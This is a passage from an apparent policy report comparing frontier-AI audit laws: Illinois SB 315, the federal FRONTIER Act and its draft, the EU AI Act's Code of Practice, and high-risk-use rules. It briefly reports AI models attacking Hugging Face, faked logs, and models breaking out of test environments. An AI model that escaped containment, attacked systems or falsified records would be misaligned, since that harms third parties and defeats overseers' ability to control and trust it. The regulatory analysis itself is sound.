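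Illinois legislators adopted the audit duty with little opposition. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the bill as a move from transparency to verification.

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty applies. Under the text the Illinois General Assembly passed, the auditor examines whether the developer has met all the requirements in the act's section on frameworks. That section also covers transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check compliance with it unless the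 developer's framework contains a similar promise.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, which would allow a large accounting firm to take the work by hiring a few specialists.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. Because the act mentions only materials, a developer might refuse to let an auditor interview engineers or rerun a test. The FRONTIER Act would also give auditors access to staff and systems.

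The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. Assessing internal controls goes a little beyond checking compliance, because the auditor has to judge how well the company organises its safety work. However, the auditor has no duty to object to a risk threshold it considers reckless.

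Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, who can request access to the report but have no clear right to see it without redactions. This restriction is odd because the same act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests. It also weakens the audit, because the developer decides what to redact before the state sees the findings. The legislature could fix this by giving both offices access to the unredacted report.

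A developer that fails to have the audit performed faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. An unfavorable audit does not itself result in a fine, but the Attorney General could use it to find violations that do.

The act sets no deadline for completing the audit. Illinois's framework duty also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first audit reports may not appear until 2029.

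An Illinois auditor could easily have confirmed OpenAI's missing risk tiers from the framework and the internal test records. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been harder to resolve, because the auditor would have had to choose between two readings of OpenAI's framework, and a court would not have to accept that choice. Even so, a reasoned opinion from someone who had seen the evidence would have been more useful than an exchange of statements between OpenAI and its critics.

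### The federal draft's separate sections

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft puts transparency and verification in separate sections.

Section 111's duties are much like those in the state laws. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a technical body in the Commerce Department.

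Section 112 would have CAISI license IVOs, and every large developer would have to retain one. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its framework and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. It could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the first audit would be due within a year of enactment, with further audits every six months. Both sections would expire after three years, so each developer would undergo about five audits.

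The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* calls the draft's approach procedural, because companies would have to show that they had managed their risks but could decide how to build their systems. That description fits section 111 but fits section 112 less well, because a developer could follow every procedure it had written and still fail the IVO's assessment. Congress could also pass section 111 without section 112, which would create something close to a national version of SB 53.

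### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of check

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its models had attacked Hugging Face. By mid-September, the House had not voted on it, and no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The bill divides the draft's single audit into two. Every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The wording closely follows Illinois's, but the scope is narrower because the auditor would not check compliance with the bill's other disclosure duties. In addition to this audit, very large developers would need to retain a licensed IVO to continually assess whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only in-house.

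The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives sets out a timetable for each assessment:

- The IVO sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about any recommended corrections.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
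- By day 30, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. Both provisions address a weakness of yearly audits, since a developer may release several models between audits.

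### How "acceptable" becomes a government standard

Under the bill, a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if its safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor must consider the likelihood and size of both the benefits and the risk.

Congress would set the standard that models must meet, and private IVOs would apply it. The Under Secretary would license an IVO only after finding every element of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet that standard. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified fell short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises the bill because it "sets one public standard". King stresses that the bill leaves technical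 standards out of the statute. Both descriptions are accurate, since Congress would fix the required result and leave the methods to the IVOs.

The definition could permit a good deal of risk. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion a year in benefits and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes. It would still pass at any probability below 5%. The more useful a model is, the more danger the standard allows, even though the people who benefit may not be the ones harmed.

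The definition also compares total benefits with total risk, so a model can pass even if another safeguard would be worth its cost. A $20 million safeguard that halved the risk would cut the expected loss by $5 billion, but the developer could skip it because the model already passes. The duty of reasonable care in SB 1047 would probably have required the safeguard. Congress could add a similar rule, or the Under Secretary might be able to impose one through the minimum requirements for assessments.

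Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, so an IVO faces more uncertainty than a compliance auditor usually does. One competent IVO might put the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 10%, and they would reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The standard has limited force against the developer. The bill provides penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day if a very large developer fails to retain an IVO, give it access or publish its report, but these penalties do not apply to falling below the acceptable level. A developer could reject every recommendation, and the IVO would record its disapproval. In an extreme case, the IVO would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. Otherwise, the main pressure would come from publicity and from lawyers seeking to show a jury a signed opinion that the company's safeguards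 were inadequate.

The bill also does not require an independent assessment before a model is released. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that companies with a strong incentive to release risky models would do the initial cost-benefit analysis themselves. An IVO might find six months later that the analysis was wrong, which is too late if the developer has already published the weights.

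### Voluntary verifiers and a register of auditors

California legislators have considered less demanding forms of outside review. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, relied on voluntary certification. In its early form, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies that had a credible plan for ensuring that developers mitigated risk acceptably, and developers could have asked one of these bodies to certify a model. Certification would have given the developer some protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

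The scheme was voluntary, so it would have placed no burden on companies that stayed out. But its reward, legal protection, would have been worth most to the developer with the most dangerous model, and if a lenient verifier had certified that model, the victims would have borne much of the loss. The FRONTIER Act instead gives legal protection to the verifier and does not change the developer's liability.

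The 2025 text of AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also accept reports of their misconduct. Such a register would help customers find auditors and avoid those with a bad record, but it would not establish that an auditor is competent. It would also do little for safety frameworks while SB 53 requires no audits.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have set up a licensing system for IVOs, but the enacted version only directs a legislative commission to study the idea.

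### Why supporters don't trust self-assessment

The main argument for audits is about incentives. A company that assesses itself chooses the tests, interprets the results and explains them to the public, all while it is waiting to launch a model. Even honest staff may interpret a borderline result in the company's favor. Outsiders already have reason to check, because OpenAI relied on an unwritten condition when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

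No developer has yet undergone an audit under any of these laws, so there is no direct evidence of how well such audits work. The closest case is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which revealed the faked logs but covered only what OpenAI had agreed to let them examine. The case is good evidence that outside investigators can find problems and that they need a legal right of access.

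An audit can also mislead people even when it is accurate. An auditor could truthfully report that xAI had kept within its old 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, and customers who heard that xAI had passed its audit might well conclude that the model was honest. Compliance audits therefore make vague or weak frameworks more of a problem, because the frameworks then seem to have an outsider's approval. It would help if each report stated prominently that the auditor has not assessed whether the framework is adequate.

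Auditors also depend on what the company wrote down at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. If a safety officer approved a release in conversation, an auditor who arrives ten months later can only ask people what they remember. Illinois requires developers to keep redacted material and audit reports, but does not generally require them to record their tests and decisions. SB 1047 included a requirement to record tests.

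### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but nobody has developed an equivalent for frontier safety frameworks. This gap matters much less when auditors check whether a company ran the tests it listed or whether a committee met before a launch, since neither check needs new science. Experts disagree widely, however, about whether a model's safeguards reduce the risk of an epidemic to an acceptable level, and licensing auditors won't resolve that disagreement.

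Few people have the technical knowledge to assess frontier models without also having ties to the companies that build them. King expects the new market to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and staff from government safety institutes. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the market will take years to set up, while the bill would displace state rules immediately.

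The FRONTIER Act's timetable partly allows for a shortage of qualified auditors. Very large developers would have a year to retain an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and officials issued the licensing rules on their 180-day deadline, developers could wait until at least the middle of 2028. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. Illinois's law has no such provision, so the developers it covers will have to find an auditor in 2028 whether or not good ones exist.

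The small number of clients makes the shortage of auditors less severe. Five to ten large developers need only five to ten compliance audits a year, which a few competent firms could handle.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Having few clients makes it harder for an IVO to stay independent. If three IVOs shared six very large developers equally, each would lose half its business when one client left. King argues that competition will reward good work because no developer wants a slow or incompetent assessor. That is probably true, but a developer may also prefer an assessor who is easily satisfied. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned large consulting fees from the company before its collapse in 2001.

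The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be strict, and the bill would also require rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing where IVOs get their money. Victims of a disaster, however, could sue an IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since few firms would assess a frontier model if one mistake could cost them billions of dollars. But with lawsuits almost ruled out, much depends on whether the Under Secretary is willing to revoke licences.

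Illinois's independence rules leave some gaps. They bar financial interests between the developer and the audit firm, but only require the firm to disclose the conflicts of individual staff, such as a former employee who still owns shares in the developer. It is also unclear whether a past consulting contract counts as a financial interest. Such overlaps can easily arise in a small field. SaferAI, for example, helped write G42's framework before scoring it.

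It would be better if the government assigned auditors and paid them from fees it collects from developers. New York will charge developers for its regulator's costs, so the idea is plausible. It would remove most of an auditor's reason to please the company, but it would also give more power to the official who assigns the work.

### Secrets and cost

Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the Great American AI Act's "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). "Entrepreneurs" is a poor fit for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but the worry is fair. Audits would increase the number of people who know how a developer protects its weights or which biological questions get past its filters, and a thief could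 bribe or deceive any of them.

Auditors can work without a copy of the weights by reading documents on the developer's premises and watching tests on its computers. But tight restrictions make an audit worse, because an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to support a critical finding. The FRONTIER Act handles this fairly well for IVOs. Developers' security rules must be narrowly tailored, and the IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access, so readers could see how much the company had kept back.

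No reliable figures for the cost of audits exist yet. A company that only just qualifies as very large spends an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI development. If a permanent IVO team of ten specialists cost $4 million a year, it would add roughly 0.1% to that spending. A yearly compliance audit should cost less. The more serious burden may fall on the developer's own safety staff, who would have to answer the auditors' questions instead of testing models.

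The government needs money and expertise too. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for all of CAISI's work. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to enforce them, the draft's duties would be "just words on paper". Private assessors reduce the number of officials a regulator needs, but the government still needs staff who can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

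### Where companies and advocates stand

Not all large AI companies oppose audits. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It had also endorsed the framework shared by the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the bill's introduction but took no position on its audits.

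A company's support for a requirement doesn't show that the requirement is weak. OpenAI would gain a single set of federal rules in exchange for the audits, and it can afford audits more easily than a smaller rival can. After the Hugging Face attack, it also had more reason than most companies to want an outsider to vouch for it.

Advocates quoted in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* warmly praise the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on audits of this kind, also praised the bill but wanted some auditing provisions clarified and state laws left in force until their federal replacements are ready. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation called the approach "light-touch". That description suits the compliance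 audit, which holds developers only to promises they chose to make. It is harder to apply to the assessment of very large developers, who would have to meet Congress's definition of acceptable risk.

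## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The European Union already has a public authority that can challenge a developer's judgement about acceptable risk. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their models' risks. Most leading companies have agreed to do this by writing a safety framework much like the American ones. They give it to the AI Office, which is part of the EU's executive body, the European Commission. The Commission can fine companies whose precautions fall short.

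### Two layers of duties

Lawmakers at first meant the AI Act to cover only applications of AI. They added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

The first set of duties applies to every general-purpose model, meaning one that people can adapt to many uses. CSIS puts the threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of California's. The developer must document the model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* summary, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

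These are mostly transparency duties, and companies have been slow to meet even the simplest. In August 2026, five days after enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported finding 39 training-data summaries. The Irish research group thought another 20 models should have had one.

The second layer applies to models with "systemic risk", which by default means those above 10^25 operations. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* also requires their developers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A systemic risk comes from a model's advanced capabilities and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

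Both layers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### From the framework to the decision to release

Article 55 doesn't explain how much evaluation or mitigation is enough. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. A group of independent experts wrote its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), with Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as the named chairs and vice-chairs. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, but the chapter states that following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

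A signatory must first write a framework and finalize it at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Much of the content is similar to what California's SB 53 requires. Unlike under SB 53, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of danger than any it has now.

The company then identifies the model's risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others and work out scenarios in which each could cause harm. Some of its tests must be open-ended, to reveal unexpected behaviour.

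After testing, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The Code allows these estimates to be in numbers or in words such as "moderate", so the company doesn't have to claim more precision than the science can yet support.

The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail.

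Suppose a developer sets three tiers for biological weapons: the model can explain textbook biology, help a trained biologist make a pathogen, or help a beginner do so. A new model reaches the second tier and comes close to the third. The developer has to explain why its safeguards are good enough for the second tier, with a margin in case its testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. If it can't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or keep the model off the market. The same rule applies to developing the model further and using it in-house. If the danger becomes clear only after release, the developer may have to restrict the model or withdraw it.

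This is close to the Seoul promise that the American states left out of their laws. It is still weaker than a standard set by regulators, because the company defines the tiers and makes the first judgement. But the company has to justify both to an authority that can disagree, and it can't rely entirely on words like "severe". When xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" in June 2026, it apparently borrowed the Code's vocabulary. The AI Office could reasonably ask xAI how it measures those criteria.

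### What the AI Office receives

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. Samwald and colleagues require much more in it than any American state requires in a transparency report:

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests
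- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their known limitations
- a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

A company can describe a test favourably in a summary, but an official who reads the random samples of what the model wrote may notice that the test was too easy or the scoring lenient. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five are too few.

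The company must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months, and sooner if something undermines the argument for safety. A serious incident or a large increase in computing time per question could require an early update. Under this rule, Google would have found it harder to leave new results for Deep Think unpublished and unreported if the changes to Deep Think materially affected what the model could do.

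Under the Code, the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale, as a regulator would in a licensing system. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith may even deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with the main argument.

### External evaluation and its exceptions

The Code normally requires independent outsiders to take part in testing a model before release. The Act itself does not require this. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", and CSIS describes a heated debate in which companies objected that the Code went beyond the law.

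The final Code lets a company do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the company can't find suitably qualified people. The first exception is sensible for a minor variant of an existing model. The second could apply so often that the rule has little effect while there are so few qualified evaluators, though the company must explain in its Model Report why the exception applies.

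After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. For the companies that have signed, these requirements fill a gap that SaferAI found in every framework it scored.

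### Incident deadlines

The Code sets four deadlines for a first report, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly caused | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights out of the developer's control | 5 days |
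| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period begins as soon as the developer reasonably suspects that the model caused the incident. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

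Under the EU rules, developers would probably have to report a theft of model weights within five days, even if nobody was hurt and no American state required a report. They would probably also have to report a chatbot's role in a single user's suicide within ten days.

The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Code's deadline applied and OpenAI learned of its models' role on 16 July, a report was due by 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public. However, it is disputed whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing. A clearer list of incidents also doesn't guarantee that companies will report them, as the RubyGems case suggests.

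### Who has signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its documentation and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code. It must still obey the AI Act, but it has not promised to give the AI Office a Model Report in the Code's form or to meet the Code's deadlines. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai are not listed as signatories either. These absences are awkward because the system is meant to cover the most capable models, and all three companies have released powerful models with open weights.

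### How the European rules differ from SB 53

| | California's SB 53 | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Must the developer find the risk acceptable before release? | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes |
| Harms covered | More than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage from one incident | Those harms, and others such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
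| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Because companies report to the AI Office under the Code, the public sees less than it does under California's law. California's large developers must publish the whole framework, apart from justified redactions. Under the Code, companies publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore know exactly how close a model came to a dangerous tier, while customers and researchers see only a short summary.

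In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, OpenAI may have given the tiers to the AI Office in its Model Reports, but outsiders can't tell. They also can't tell whether xAI explained its June revision to the AI Office, because the Code requires a log of changes but doesn't clearly require xAI to publish it. A company covered by both laws has to satisfy both officials and the public, which is probably better than having only one of them, because officials can examine secrets that would be dangerous to publish and the public can notice if officials do nothing.

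The EU and California differ far more in their fines than in the documents they require. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine of 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. In the earlier example of a company that gained $7.7 million by skipping a week of testing, the European fine could far exceed the gain. This comparison is rough because the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules and need not impose the maximum.

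The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, including laboratories that spend heavily but have little revenue. California's penalties don't apply to those laboratories.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". This makes it harder for a company to avoid the larger penalty by failing to cooperate.

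The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets officials evaluating a model ask for its weights, its source code and the computers that run it. They may also order the developer to turn off logging that would show what they are testing, so that the company can't prepare the model for their questions. The Commission chooses any outside experts and checks them for financial ties to developers over at least the previous twelve months. This avoids the main weakness of the American audit proposals, which let the company pick its own examiner.

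In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. A company facing a fine can see the evidence against it and gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

The office is small for such strong powers. Around 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports them. US pressure is a further constraint. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law, and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Bertuzzi that the administration might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American business.

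### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By 31 July, two days before its powers took effect, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September it had sent developers it did not name its first formal requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)).

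In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape, external evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models. The AI Office could insist on a reply whether or not a reporting duty applied, the question that had occupied California's emergency office.

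On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence is the Act's exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both companies' models broke out during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over the incidents.

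There are two fairly good replies. First, Article 55 requires developers to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale, which would make little sense if nothing before release counted. Second, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If that preview was available in Europe, the exemption should be harder to claim for that model than for the unreleased one.

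The Code also supports the Commission's reading, since signatories promise to manage risk throughout development. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law it explains. If a court accepted the companies' argument, European officials would have little authority over the months of internal use before a model's release, when the most serious known incidents of 2026 took place, even though detailed rules would apply on the day of release.

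### Whether European rules delay new models

Technology companies argue that the AI Act slows innovation by making them spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. Bertuzzi suggests that in practice some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks late.

The best evidence is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026), which compares when 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached Europe and the United States. The releases date from June 2018 to May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

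Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available. The one clear case in the EU was Claude 3 Opus, which ranked highest on an index of capabilities when its web version arrived 71 days late. Developers in the EU could use it through Anthropic's API from the first day. The UK had no such case.

The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. They tentatively identified regulation as the main cause of 56. This was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video were affected more than those that handle text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

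That finding is weaker evidence than it seems that the AI Act does not delay releases. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the eight years studied, and the Commission could not enforce them in that time. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers cautioned that the Act might create barriers later.

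The causes are also uncertain. The researchers inferred them from public sources, and companies don't always explain a delay. When they do, they have a reason to blame the law rather than admit that a product wasn't ready or that they lacked computing power. Markeviciute (2026) notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies increasingly cite European rules. The comparison with the United States would also miss a delay if a company held back a launch everywhere to finish its European paperwork.

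The recent trend gives the industry's complaint little support. Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies withheld no publicly released model from the EU or the UK, though they limited a few models to selected organisations. American export controls then led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos. The US government has therefore lately done more than the EU to keep frontier models out of Europe.

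The Code's timetable gives no obvious reason for long delays either. A company doesn't have to wait for approval, and it can send the full Model Report after the launch if the AI Office trusts the company. The extra time would come mainly from outside evaluation and from further work on a model whose risks the company can't justify. The rules are meant to delay a launch when that further work is needed, so it would be a mistake to treat such a delay simply as a drawback.

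Releases since August 2026 will be a fairer test of whether the AI Act delays models in the EU. The UK has data protection law much like the EU's but no AI Act, so if models start to launch on time in the UK but late in the EU, the Act will be a much more likely cause than it is now.

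## Laws on high-risk uses of AI

The European rules on general-purpose models and the American frontier laws both apply to companies that build models. The main alternative is to regulate the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home, a university place or urgent medical care. Such a law applies regardless of how much computation went into the system, so it can cover a scoring program that a small company wrote ten years ago. It can also cover the deployer, meaning the bank, landlord or hospital that uses the program.

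The two best-known examples are the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Neither has applied in practice. The EU has postponed its rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Colorado repealed its law in May 2026, about six weeks before it was due to take effect, and replaced it with a narrower one.

### Which systems are high-risk in the EU

The AI Act defines high-risk systems through two lists. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Those in essential services include credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, decisions on public benefits, and emergency triage. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product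 covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. For example, software that flags life-threatening calls in an emergency queue is high-risk, even though a human call-taker decides how to respond. Software that only transcribes the calls is not high-risk. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can claim an exemption from Annex III if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. The provider must still record its reasons and register the system.

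### What the provider must do

The Act's main requirements for a high-risk system are as follows:

1. Risk management: the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, tests the system against measures it set beforehand, and reduces the risks until what remains is acceptable. It repeats this throughout the system's life.
2. Data governance: the training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess, and as free of errors as possible. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination.
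3. Technical file: before selling the system, the provider documents how it works, how it performed in tests and how it meets the law. Authorities can ask for the file for ten years.
4. Human oversight: the design must let a person understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, and override or stop it.
5. Conformity assessment: someone checks that the system meets all the requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. Medical devices and similar products go through the assessment that product law already requires.
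6. Registration: the provider enters most Annex III systems in an EU database.

Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Providers and deployers face the same maximum fine as developers of general-purpose models, though smaller companies have a lower cap.

The government sets the standard here much more than under SB 53, but it still leaves a good deal to the provider. The Act doesn't specify how many good applicants a hiring program may wrongly reject. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for such details, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply. Until the standards exist, a company that ranks job applicants has to judge for itself how much error is acceptable.

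### The new European dates

Those standards, the national authorities and the assessors were all late. In July 2026, the EU therefore postponed the high-risk rules through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act.

| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
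| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that selling a single unit in time is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A software company could therefore sell its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 and keep selling that version for years without meeting the new rules. This gives companies a reason to launch early and leave flawed designs unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

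The amendments also lighten some duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that simplified documents and lower fines, once reserved for small and medium-sized firms, now extend to larger firms with fewer than 750 employees. The Commission can also limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. But the six requirements remain, so the amendments mostly delay the EU's high-risk regime.

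### Colorado's original law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024. It addressed algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system causes unlawful differences in treatment on grounds such as race, sex or disability. IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act* explains that developers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination when customers used a system as intended.

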